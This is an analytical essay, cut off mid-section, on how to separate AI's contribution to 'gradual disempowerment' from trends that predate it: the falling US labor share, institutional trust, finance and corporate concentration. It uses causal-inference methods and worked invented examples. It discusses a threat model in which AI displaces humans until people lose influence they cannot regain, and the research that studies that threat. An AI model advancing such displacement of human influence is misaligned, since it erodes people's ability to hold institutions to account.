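# Separating the effects of AI on human influence from trends that began before it

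## The claim and the question of cause

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasting it with the abrupt takeovers that writers on AI safety discuss more often. By October 2026 it had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Some writers think the process has already begun. They point to a falling labor share (the percentage of an economy's income that goes to workers), declining trust in institutions, a larger finance sector and the dominance of a few online platforms. All of these trends began before generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request. It is still unclear how much of what has happened since generative AI arrived can be attributed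 to AI.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

The argument starts from an explanation of why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People have some explicit control through voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add an implicit kind, which people have because economies, states and cultures have always run on human work and thought. A government needs people to earn the income it taxes, to staff its offices and army, and to go along with its rule. A company needs employees and customers. As long as institutions need people in these ways, one that treats them very badly damages itself. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit.

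Rentier states, which rely on revenue from oil or other natural resources, are a partial precedent. Their rulers depend less on taxing what citizens earn, so they have less reason to answer to those citizens.

AI could extend that situation to everyone. Suppose AI systems come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Employers who switch to AI take business from those who don't, whatever either group would have preferred. Wages shrink as a source of income, and governments collect less tax from them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper, concludes that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. The losses also compound, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion,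 which makes it harder for voters to protect their position by law. All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues describe the endpoint as a loss of influence that people can no longer undo.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that if AI systems own nothing, all the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. On this view, the economic argument leads to an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if something else also happened, such as AI systems failing to pursue their owners' interests. A falling labor share would therefore show that most people, who work for a living, had lost leverage, but not that humans collectively had lost control of the economy.

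The same notes suggest that much of the work on the problem can wait, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable only if people can recognise AI's part in a trend while that part is still small.

### The signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and the state. The economic measures are AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and how often and how deeply people interact with AI. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security,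 and how well ordinary democratic mechanisms still work.

Of the trends that people usually cite as early signs, this list includes only the labor share, and only as a quantity to monitor. It omits trust in institutions, the size of the finance sector and the dominance of platforms. According to the same paper, the US labor share has been around 60% for more than a century, which does not suggest a collapse.

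Most of the proposed measures count what AI does. The share of corporate decisions that AI makes, for example, was close to zero not long ago, so an older cause doesn't explain its rise. But such a count is only indirect evidence of what people have lost, because AI could make thousands of a company's decisions the same way its managers would have. The labor share and trust in institutions are closer to what people worry about, but they can also change because of globalisation, recessions, scandals, tax law and much else.

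Researchers have done little so far to resolve this. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond D, 2025), a list of open problems by a co-author of the original paper, asks which features of the world are good indicators, how to measure, forecast and combine them, and how to act on them without encouraging people to manipulate them. The list does not include how to separate AI from other causes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which considers the military version of the problem, calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and expects that methods such as time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might then detect it early. Studies of individual users do not resolve the question either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowering patterns in real conversations with chatbots, but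 distinguishes these from gradual disempowerment, which it regards as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

When something that was already getting worse gets worse again, this may be only weak evidence that AI is contributing. Suppose trust in an institution has fallen for thirty years and falls further this year. Someone who believes AI is eroding trust would have expected this, and so would someone who believes AI has nothing to do with it. If the first person gave a further fall a 95% chance and the second gave it 90%, seeing the fall should multiply the odds in favour of the first view by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence, however alarming the fall may be.

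The age of the trends does not count much against the theory of gradual disempowerment, which predicts that they should be older than AI. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that gradual disempowerment is in a sense "business as usual", because economic, cultural and geopolitical forces already push societies toward outcomes that nobody would endorse, and that AI would strengthen those forces and remove some of the safeguards. The theory's supporters therefore cannot cite the trends alone as confirmation.

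### Observed outcome minus counterfactual

What would count as evidence is a difference. Let Y₁ be the outcome that people observe, such as the labor share in 2026, and let Y₀ be what the same outcome would have been in the same year without AI. The AI contribution A is then

A = Y₁ − Y₀

Statisticians call Y₀ the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because 2026 happened only once and AI was part of it. Every method for estimating A is a way of finding a believable substitute for Y₀, and when a method fails, the reason is usually a bad substitute.

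In this invented example, two industries have the labor shares below, in percent. The first starts using generative AI at the end of 2022, and the second never does.

| Industry | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI from the end of 2022 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| Does not use it | 66 | 63 | 60 | 57 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole four-point fall in the industry's labor share, from 62 to 58, counts as an effect of AI. This assumes that the share would otherwise have stayed at 62, which is odd because it had been falling by three points every four years.

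The second industry serves as a comparison group because it went through the same years without the cause under study. Its labor share fell by three points after 2022. If the first industry's share would also have fallen by three points without AI, its counterfactual for 2026 is 62 − 3 = 59, and the AI contribution is 58 − 59 = −1. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change over time from the other's. The two industries can start at different levels, as they do here, but the method assumes that their labor shares would have changed by the same amount without AI. This assumption is called parallel trends.

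The earlier columns of the table help check this estimate. Both industries lost three points between 2014 and 2018 and three more between 2018 and 2022, so the same subtraction gives zero for each period, as it should for years when neither industry used generative AI. A check like this, on a time or group that the cause could not have affected, is called a placebo test. If the first industry had stood at 66 in 2018 instead of 65, it would have lost four points by 2022 while the other lost three. Because that extra decline would have come before the industry used AI, it would be hard to defend attributing the later extra decline to AI.

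Passing the test does not rule out other causes, though. Suppose that interest rates rise sharply in 2022 and that the first industry relies more heavily on borrowed money. Higher rates alone might lower its labor share by an extra point. The counterfactual would then be 58, and the AI contribution would be zero. Interest rates would be a confounder, a separate cause that affects the outcome and happens to be correlated with the cause under study. Their effect does not appear in the earlier columns because rates had not yet risen.

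Rising interest rates can be mistaken for an effect of AI on unemployment. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) studied unemployment in US occupations according to how much of their work language models could affect. When they dated the arrival of AI to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and left interest rates out of the model, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after that date. But the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier. Once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently, the apparent effect of AI was no longer statistically significant.

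A comparison group can also mislead when AI affects it indirectly. If workers who lose their jobs in the first industry look for work in the second and push down wages there, part of the second industry's three-point fall is also due to AI. This effect, called a spillover, would make AI's contribution look smaller than it is.

### Starting a trend, speeding it up and making it harder to reverse

People who argue about whether AI is "behind" a trend are often asking different questions. Some are asking whether AI started the trend, others whether AI has sped it up, and others whether AI has changed how it works so that it has become harder to reverse.

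AI did not start the trends that began decades ago, at least if AI means the systems of the past few years, but it could still have sped them up. AI did not start the decline in the invented table either, yet that decline went from three points every four years to four. Whether AI has sped up a trend depends on the rate of change before and after AI arrived, and on what the rate would have been without it, so an early start alone can't answer the question. An early start does raise the standard of proof, because old trends speed up and slow down for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher has to show that the latest change is larger than those ordinary variations and that no confounder accounts for it.

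The speed of a trend may not show whether it can be reversed. Suppose the labor share in some industry falls by two percentage points in every recession. Before AI, it recovers within three years as firms rehire, but after AI, firms discover during the recession that software can do the work, and they never rehire. The decline looks the same in both cases, so a researcher who measured only its rate would find no AI contribution, even though the mechanism had changed in the way the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. The evidence would appear later, when the labor share failed to recover.

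This last question is also the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Workers who lose ground while the economy still needs them can strike, quit, organise or vote for a different government, and they have sometimes won back what they lost. If the economy no longer needs them, several of those remedies stop working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires that surviving people both lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. It also points out that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, since a society might hand over a great deal of work and keep the ability to take it back.

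A change that AI makes faster is therefore not necessarily harder to reverse. For example, AI might lower the labor share quickly, but a change in taxes could offset the drop within a year or two. Hardly anyone has yet tried to reverse an AI-driven change on a large scale, so there is very little data on reversibility, and claims about it rest mostly on theory for now.

### When AI begins

Researchers don't agree on what to remove when they imagine the world "without AI", and the choice can change the answer severalfold.

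One option is to start with the machine learning of the 2010s, especially recommender systems, which decide which posts and videos people see. *Memetic Capture* (2026) counts these as AI and claims that within a decade of deployment they had radicalised political debate, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. (Its only citation for this is from 2014, which seems early for evidence about a decade of effects.) On this definition, AI could be partly responsible for falling trust and the dominance of platforms well before chatbots were widely used. Raymond D instead lists recommendation algorithms, along with the printing press and the internet, as historical parallels to gradual disempowerment, which makes them a precedent for it rather than its first stage, as *Memetic Capture* treats them.

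Frank and colleagues argue that no single release separates "before AI" from "after AI". Most studies of AI's effect on jobs use the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing line, which is convenient because public use of AI rose so abruptly then. But language models were improving before the launch and kept improving after it. The length of the tasks they complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months on average since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Employers may also respond to what they expect AI to do, and those expectations aren't tied to any release date.

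Job prospects in occupations exposed to AI worsened before ChatGPT was released, but Frank and colleagues conclude that an earlier generation of AI is probably not the cause. They found that unemployment risk in those occupations began to rise in early 2022. GitHub's Copilot, a tool that completes computer code, became publicly available only that June. It was also useful mainly to programmers, whereas the risk rose in office administration, architecture and legal work too.

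One could start as late as the agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The theory is about replacing people, and an agent that finishes a day's work is a better candidate for that than a chatbot that drafts an email. But their record is still very short. The unemployment data that Frank and colleagues use end in October 2025, so a finding of little or no effect in those data applies to chatbots much more than to agents.

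The invented industry from the table shows how much the estimate depends on the starting date. Suppose the industry had used older machine-learning software since 2014, and that this software caused one of the three points it lost every four years. A researcher who starts at the end of 2022 treats that software as part of the background trend, so the counterfactual for 2026 is still 59 and the AI contribution is −1. A researcher who starts in 2014 has to remove the effect of the older software as well. Without any machine learning, the industry would have lost two points every four years, falling from 68 in 2014 to 62 in 2026. The observed figure is still 58, so the AI contribution is −4.

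Neither researcher is mistaken, because they are answering different questions. One has estimated what generative AI added to a world that already had machine learning, and the other what machine learning of every kind has done since 2014. People go wrong when they use the first estimate to answer the second question, or blame a product from 2022 for a decline that began in the 2010s. Starting in 2014 also makes the effect harder to estimate, because it requires a comparison group that went without recommender systems and other machine learning for more than a decade, and by 2026 few industries or countries fit that description.

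## Long time series and tests for a break in trend

No country can be compared with an identical one that went without AI, so the obvious alternative is to compare it with its own past. A researcher extends the old trend to the present and checks whether the actual figures differ from it. This works only if the old trend was steady and its causes kept operating. Both conditions are in doubt for the labor share, trust, finance and concentration.

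### The labor share

US workers received 52.8% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The newsletter Popular Information points out that the share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. That eleven-point fall is a little exaggerated, because early 2000 was a spike. Measured from the quarter before, when the share was 61.8% according to an older Bureau of Labor Statistics table, the fall is nine points. The share is now well below the roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give as its level for more than a century.

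Economists date the start of the decline in the US labor share anywhere from 1947 to 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described a decline through most of the postwar era, from 65.8% in early 1947 to 62.8% at the end of 2000. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, in a November speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), put the start in 2001, after the share had stayed between 60% and 65% for half a century. *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* (Cauvel and Pacitti, 2021) dates it from the 1970s. The share drifted down by about three points in the first fifty years and then fell much faster, which helps reconcile these accounts. It reached 56.0% at the end of 2011 and recovered to 58.4% by late 2016.

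Internationally, the fall in labor's share of income is usually dated from about 1980. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, 2014) found that the share of corporate income going to workers had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since then, with declines in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later objected that the figures for many countries mix in housing and the self-employed. With those removed, they found the share roughly stable in most major economies outside the United States. If they are right, the decline that people cite as a worldwide sign of disempowerment happened mostly in the United States.

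The American figure also has measurement problems. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the published decline in the US labor share came from this kind of imputation. In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attributed the entire long decline to an accounting change, under which statisticians began to treat software and research spending as investment. That change raises measured income but not measured pay, which lowers the labor share.

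The level of the workers' share also depends on how it is defined. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Revisions also affect the measured labor share. The jobs site Indeed Hiring Lab reported the official figure of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which the bureau later lowered to 53.7%. Older figures have changed more. The bureau's current index sets 2017 at 100 and puts the second quarter of 2026 at 94.4, which implies a labor share of about 56% in 2017. The figure first published for late 2016 was 58.4%, and the share changed little between then and 2017. Revisions therefore seem to have lowered the level by about two percentage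 points, which is as much as anyone might attribute to AI so far.

#### What pushed it down before AI

Most economists accept several of the possible causes of the fall in labour's share of income. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* lists technology built into new equipment, automated production, globalisation and the rise of China, workers' weaker bargaining power, and dominant firms' greater power to set prices. Karabarbounis's later review, *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, discusses many of the same causes.

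Globalization fits the timing of the fall in labor's share of income in the United States. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and American manufacturers moved their most labor-intensive work abroad. The production that stayed needed more machinery and fewer people. Automation lowers labor's share directly, since a firm that buys a machine to do a worker's task pays the machine's owner instead of the worker. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to the falling price of equipment, especially computers.

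Dominant firms can lower the labor share even if no firm changes how it treats its workers. David Autor and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), pointed out that the largest and most productive firms in an industry tend to spend less of their revenue on wages. As customers move to those firms, the industry's labor share falls. A related explanation is a rise in markups, the amount by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average US markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Critics replied that the estimate treats marketing and management as overhead, and that counting them as production costs removes most of the increase.

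ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) disputes the whole market-power explanation. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argued that almost none of the income labor lost had gone to profits. Most had gone to rent, including the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves. This objection holds up poorly for the most recent years. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reported that US profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the same quarter that labor's share hit a record low.

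Union membership fell from about 20% of US employees in 1983 to about 10% in the mid-2020s. Cauvel and Pacitti think most of the other causes work through bargaining power, which they measure by how much workers stand to lose if they lose their jobs. Trade, automation and concentration all increase that loss, so workers settle for less. In a similar result for manufacturing, reported in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, researchers estimated that production workers received their full competitive value in 1972 but only about half of it by 2014. They also found signs of technological change.

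Taken at face value, these estimates of why labor's share of income fell cannot all be true. They attribute half of the decline to cheaper equipment, a third to the treatment of the self-employed, and all of it to the accounting for software. *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* attributes another quarter to concentrated ownership by large investment funds. The estimates cover different periods and data series, so adding them up isn't quite fair. Still, economists have studied this decline for two decades, and most of it happened between 2000 and 2011, yet they have not agreed on how much each cause contributed, so it would be surprising if they could already separate out the effect of AI.

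### Trust in institutions

The largest study of trust in institutions combined 3,377 surveys of more than five million people in 143 countries, conducted between 1958 and 2019. Viktor Valgarðsson of the University of Southampton led it, and the university's *Democracy in crisis* (2025) gives the main results. Because surveys word their questions differently, the team classified every answer as trusting or not trusting and used a statistical model to separate changes in opinion from differences between questionnaires.

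They found that trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points across the world's democracies between 1990 and 2019, and that trust in governments and political parties also fell. Over the same years, trust in the police rose by about 13 points, trust in the civil service also rose, and trust in the legal system stayed roughly level. Trust in parliament fell in 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Brazil and South Korea, and rose in six: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Ecuador and New Zealand.

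The decline in trust is specific to the people voters elect, whereas a general loss of respect for authority should have reduced trust in the police as well. This points toward causes such as poor economic performance, scandals, polarisation and parties that have lost touch with their supporters. The timing supports an economic cause, because trust in parliaments and governments dropped sharply after the financial crisis of 2008, but it doesn't fit every region. In Latin America trust was rising until about 2014 and then fell quickly, and in Asia and the Pacific the researchers saw no overall decline.

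When trust began to decline depends heavily on the country. In the United States, 73% of people told pollsters in 1958 that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and the figure has been around 20% since about 2010. Much of the fall came between the mid-1960s and the end of the 1970s, during the years of the Vietnam War and Watergate. Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed, and the political scientist Pippa Norris has long argued that trust mostly shows "trendless fluctuations". Valgarðsson and colleagues think this disagreement arose partly because earlier researchers had looked at different institutions, years and countries. The size of the decline is also uncertain. Valgarðsson and colleagues estimate that trust in parliament has fallen by nine points since 1990, but when they used an older method of combining surveys, the fall was about 18 points.

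All of these data stop in 2019, so they can only provide a baseline for the years of generative AI. Trust in parliaments fell by nine points in 29 years, or about 0.3 points a year. On that trend, it should have fallen by roughly 1.2 points in the four years after ChatGPT's launch, and if AI had doubled the rate of decline, it would have fallen by another 1.2. An ordinary survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points either way. Pooling many surveys would reduce this error, but a new scandal or a bad recession would still move the figures by more than 1.2 points. Comparing national averages before and after the launch therefore has little chance of detecting an effect of AI on trust. Experiments on individuals are better suited to that.

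### Finance and large firms

Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein, in *The Growth of Finance* (2013), put the financial sector at 2.8% of US GDP in 1950, 4.9% in 1980 and 8.3% in 2006. They attributed much of the growth after 1980 to fees for managing investments and to the expansion of household borrowing, especially mortgages. Other common explanations are deregulation and the move to private retirement saving. The growth looks less like a one-way trend over a longer period, because Thomas Philippon's estimates, which go back to the nineteenth century, show finance growing quickly until about 1930 and then shrinking for two decades.

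Since the 2008 crisis, finance's share of GDP has stayed near its earlier peak without a clear upward trend. Anyone who cites a growing finance sector as evidence of AI's influence is mostly citing growth that ended about sixteen years before ChatGPT. A large finance sector may still have a lot of political influence, but the claim would then have to be that AI keeps the sector large, rather than that AI makes it grow.

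Finance's output is also hard to measure. Banks charge for many services through the gap between the interest they collect and the interest they pay, and statisticians use that gap to estimate output. The gap widens when lending becomes riskier, so measured output can rise just because risk has risen. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, noted that the UK national accounts recorded very rapid growth in financial output at the end of 2008, when the banking system was close to collapse. Finance's apparent growth also depends on the measure used. Its share of US corporate profits climbed much further than its share of GDP, to about 40% in the early 2000s, and then collapsed in the crisis.

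Finance may also have contributed to the falling labor share. *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* found that when large institutions came to own more of a company, its workers lost income and its shareholders gained, with no improvement in productivity. The superstar explanation similarly links the falling labor share to market concentration. People who list a falling labor share, a larger finance sector and dominant firms as independent signs of disempowerment are partly counting the same development several times.

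Corporate concentration is the oldest of these trends. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1% of US corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the late 2010s. Within industries, the increase is more recent and smaller. Autor and colleagues calculated that the four largest firms in a typical manufacturing industry had 38% of sales in 1982 and 43% in 2012. In retail, their share rose from 15% to 30%.

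Economists disagree about whether these figures mean less competition. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that concentration rose nationally but fell in most local markets, and ITIF makes the same point. When a national chain opens in a town that had one shop, the chain becomes larger nationwide, but the town's shoppers now have two places to go. Proposed causes of the national rise include the high fixed cost of good software, which large firms can spread over more customers, as well as mergers, lax antitrust enforcement and efficiency.

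Online platforms have a shorter history. Amit Mehta, the US judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, found that it handled about 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020. Google therefore dominated search before ChatGPT was released. The usual explanations are network effects, acquisitions and Google's payments to be the default search engine. Whether other platforms are monopolies is disputed, because the answer depends on which services count as competitors. In November 2025 another US judge, James Boasberg, rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking, largely because he counted TikTok and YouTube as rivals.

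If recommender systems count as AI, the years before 2022 cannot serve as an AI-free baseline for platforms. Testing whether generative AI now strengthens large firms or helps their challengers requires data on individual companies.

### Projecting the old trend forward

The standard way to look for AI's effect in a single series is the interrupted time series. The researcher fits a line to the years before the supposed cause, extends it past that date, and measures the gap between the extended line and the actual figures. The extended line takes the place of Y₀, the outcome without AI, so the gap is the estimate of AI's contribution. Researchers often do both steps in one equation:

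Yₜ = α + βt + γDₜ + δDₜ(t − T) + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome in year t, T is the date of the interruption, and Dₜ is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The line starts at level α and has slope β before the interruption. At the interruption, its level jumps by γ and its slope changes by δ. The error term ε is the variation left over in each year. If AI has sped up a decline, δ should be negative.

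The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* is an annual labor share series that covers 1987 to 2024. Its values are a few points higher than the quarterly headline figures, so the two should not be mixed, but both series follow a similar path. The annual labor share was 67.7% in 2000, 61.2% in both 2010 and 2019, and 58.3% in 2024. The fitted trend line has to stop in 2019 to exclude the pandemic. It could reasonably start in 2000, when the steep decline began, or in 2010, after the financial crisis.

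| Year | Actual (%) | Projected from 2000–2019 | Gap | Projected from 2010–2019 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 59.2 | 59.0 | +0.2 | 61.4 | −2.2 |
| 2022 | 58.9 | 58.7 | +0.2 | 61.4 | −2.5 |
| 2023 | 58.1 | 58.3 | −0.2 | 61.4 | −3.3 |
| 2024 | 58.3 | 58.0 | +0.3 | 61.4 | −3.1 |

Researchers using the same data can reach different conclusions by choosing different but reasonable starting years. A trend line starting in 2000 falls by 0.35 percentage points a year, and workers' share of business income in 2024 was very slightly above it. If the line starts in 2010, it is nearly flat, and workers' share in 2024 was more than three percentage points below it.

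Neither line is convincing. The line from 2000 was already off by 1.5 points in 2019, because the decline it extends had stopped years earlier. It matches the 2024 figure only because the share fell back to the line after 2019. The line from 2010 fits the years it is based on very well, but extending it means assuming that a decade of stability would have continued through a pandemic.

Most of the three-point gap also appeared too early for generative AI to have caused it. The gap was already 2.5 points in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Only about 0.6 points were added over the next two years. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, sees something similar in the return on capital, which has moved to a higher level since the pandemic.

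A placebo test gives an idea of how large a gap must be to deserve attention. The annual series contains nineteen ten-year periods, from 1987–1996 to 2005–2014, that can be projected five years ahead without reaching the pandemic. The projections missed by 2.4 points on average. Six missed by more than the 3.1 points found for 2024, and the largest miss was 4.3 points. The periods overlap, so these are not nineteen independent trials, but they show that straight-line forecasts of the labor share often miss by two or three points.

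Ending the fit in 2022, so that the interruption coincides with ChatGPT's release, changes the answer again. The gap in 2024 is then zero if the fit starts in 2000 and −1.5 points if it starts in 2010. But this leaves only two years of data after the interruption. A line can pass exactly through any two points, so γ and δ would fit them perfectly, with no error left to judge the fit by.

Formal tests for a structural break, which search a series for the date its behaviour changed, run into the same difficulty. They need enough observations on both sides of a candidate date, so researchers commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the series from the search. For quarterly data since 1947, that excludes about the last twelve years. A researcher can choose a date in advance and test only that one, but then has to defend the choice, and has only about fifteen quarters of data since ChatGPT's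 launch. Quarters with a high labor share also tend to follow one another, so these fifteen observations carry less information than fifteen independent ones would.

### Comparing the pandemic decline with earlier recessions

One way to avoid relying on a straight-line trend is to compare the recent decline in the labor share with earlier ones. Four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did this in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, to find out whether the fall after the pandemic continued an existing pattern or was something new.

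They first compared the labor share's path through successive recessions and recoveries. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, because output fell faster than pay, then declined in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, it fell more steeply and never properly rebounded. The path after 2019 looked more like the older cycles. The share jumped, then declined modestly and flattened, ending 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. Judging by past cycles, a rebound would require a longer expansion.

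The share had already failed to rebound twice before generative AI existed, so a third failure would be weak evidence that AI had made the decline harder to reverse, unless researchers could also show that firms had replaced the missing workers with AI.

The economists then asked whether the fall happened inside industries or came from a shift toward industries that pay out less of their income. The national share is a weighted average of industry shares, L = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is industry i's part of total output and sᵢ is the percentage of that output that it pays to workers. A change in L can therefore be split in two:

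ΔL = Σ w̄ᵢ Δsᵢ + Σ s̄ᵢ Δwᵢ

The bars stand for averages of the first and last year. The first sum is the change within industries. The second is the change between them, which would be negative if, say, health care shrank and manufacturing grew, since health care spends much more of its income on workers. A split of this kind has been applied to wages and salaries alone, without benefits, for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. In all three periods the decline came from within industries, and movement between industries contributed little or nothing. Output shifted a great deal between sectors in 2020, but the shift soon eased, whereas it had kept growing after the two earlier recessions.

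Liberty Street Economics concludes that the decline does not differ from earlier ones in its timing or in where it occurred, and that there is little evidence it will develop differently. This is persuasive for the history up to 2024, and it should make people sceptical of a chart that simply marks ChatGPT's launch on a falling line.

The calculation is weaker evidence about causes. AI would produce a decline within industries if firms across the economy used it to do the work of employees, but so would higher markups, weaker bargaining power and older kinds of automation. The calculation also used only fourteen broad sectors. If customers moved from a firm with many staff to a rival in the same sector with few, it would count that as a change within the sector, even if neither firm altered its pay or staffing. Autor and colleagues consider this movement of customers between firms the most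 important process.

In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston used a finer division of industries and tried to separate two of the causes. They found that the fall in labor's share of income since the pandemic was spread across many industries and did not depend on the choice of measure. Technological change seemed to play some role. They found less evidence for a rise in market power on its own, though technology might also have increased market power.

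This is consistent with the New York result, since the long-standing causes behind an old pattern could include technology. That technology need not be AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom and came from ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

### How AI could be present without a visible break

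The figures have changed since the New York economists published in June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* index fell from 95.5 in the first quarter of 2026 to 94.4 in the second and 93.7 in the third. In an earlier release, the index was 99.6 at the end of 2019. The total decline since the pandemic is now a little over three percentage points. About a third of it happened in the first three quarters of 2026, just as companies were deploying AI agents, which might look like a break in the trend.

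Inflation is a simpler explanation for much of the latest drop in the labor share, which equals hourly pay divided by output per hour and by the price of that output. In the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 2.4% and output per hour at 1.2%, while prices rose at 7.4%. Together, these rates lower the labor share by about 0.8 percentage points in a quarter, close to the fall from 53.7% to 52.8% the bureau reported. If prices had risen at 2.4%, as they did in 2025, and nothing else had changed, the drop would have been less than 0.2 points. Roytburg attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. Wages usually adjust more slowly than prices, so some of the loss may reverse.

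One would also expect replacement by AI to appear first in output per hour, because firms would produce the same amount with fewer people. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at a rate of 1.4% that quarter, below its average of 2.1% since 1947. AI could have held wages down in other ways, such as by making employees afraid to ask for a raise, but that quarter's figures show no particular sign of sudden, widespread replacement.

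The pandemic causes a more lasting problem. Lockdowns, relief payments, a shortage of workers in 2021 and a burst of inflation all affected the labor share within about three years, immediately before generative AI became popular. Some of those effects wore off, but nobody knows exactly how fast. In the annual series, the labor share fell from 58.9% in 2022 to 58.3% in 2024. If the counterfactual is a one-point recovery, as sometimes happened late in expansions before 2000, the share would have reached 59.9%, and the shortfall is 1.6 points. If it is no change from 2022, the shortfall is 0.6 points. If the aftermath of the pandemic was still lowering the share by 0.3 points a year, there is no shortfall. AI might account for all, some or none of any shortfall, and the national figures are equally consistent with each of these possibilities.

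A trend that continues unchanged doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because a new cause can replace an old one. The Boston Fed's earlier paper on wages and markups suggests that some causes of the decline of the 2000s had largely faded by the 2010s. China's entry into the World Trade Organization was a one-time event, and private-sector unions had few members left to lose. For example, trade and weaker unions might once have caused a decline of 0.35 points a year. If their effect fades to zero while AI begins to cause the same decline, the trend continues and no test will find a break, even though AI now causes the entire annual decline.

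It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and attribute a break in trend to AI when something else, such as a wave of mergers, caused it at the time AI arrived. National totals cannot separate the two cases because they combine everyone in the country into one series. Separating them requires comparing groups that AI has affected to different degrees.

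## Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI

A language model can do much of a bookkeeper's work and very little of a plumber's, but bookkeepers and plumbers live through the same pandemics, recessions and inflation. If AI is reducing the demand for human work, employment in jobs like bookkeeping should fall behind employment in jobs like plumbing after AI arrives. Much of the research on AI and jobs since 2022 looks for that gap. The method needs only a score for how much of each job's work AI could do, not data on which employers use AI.

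### Scoring the jobs

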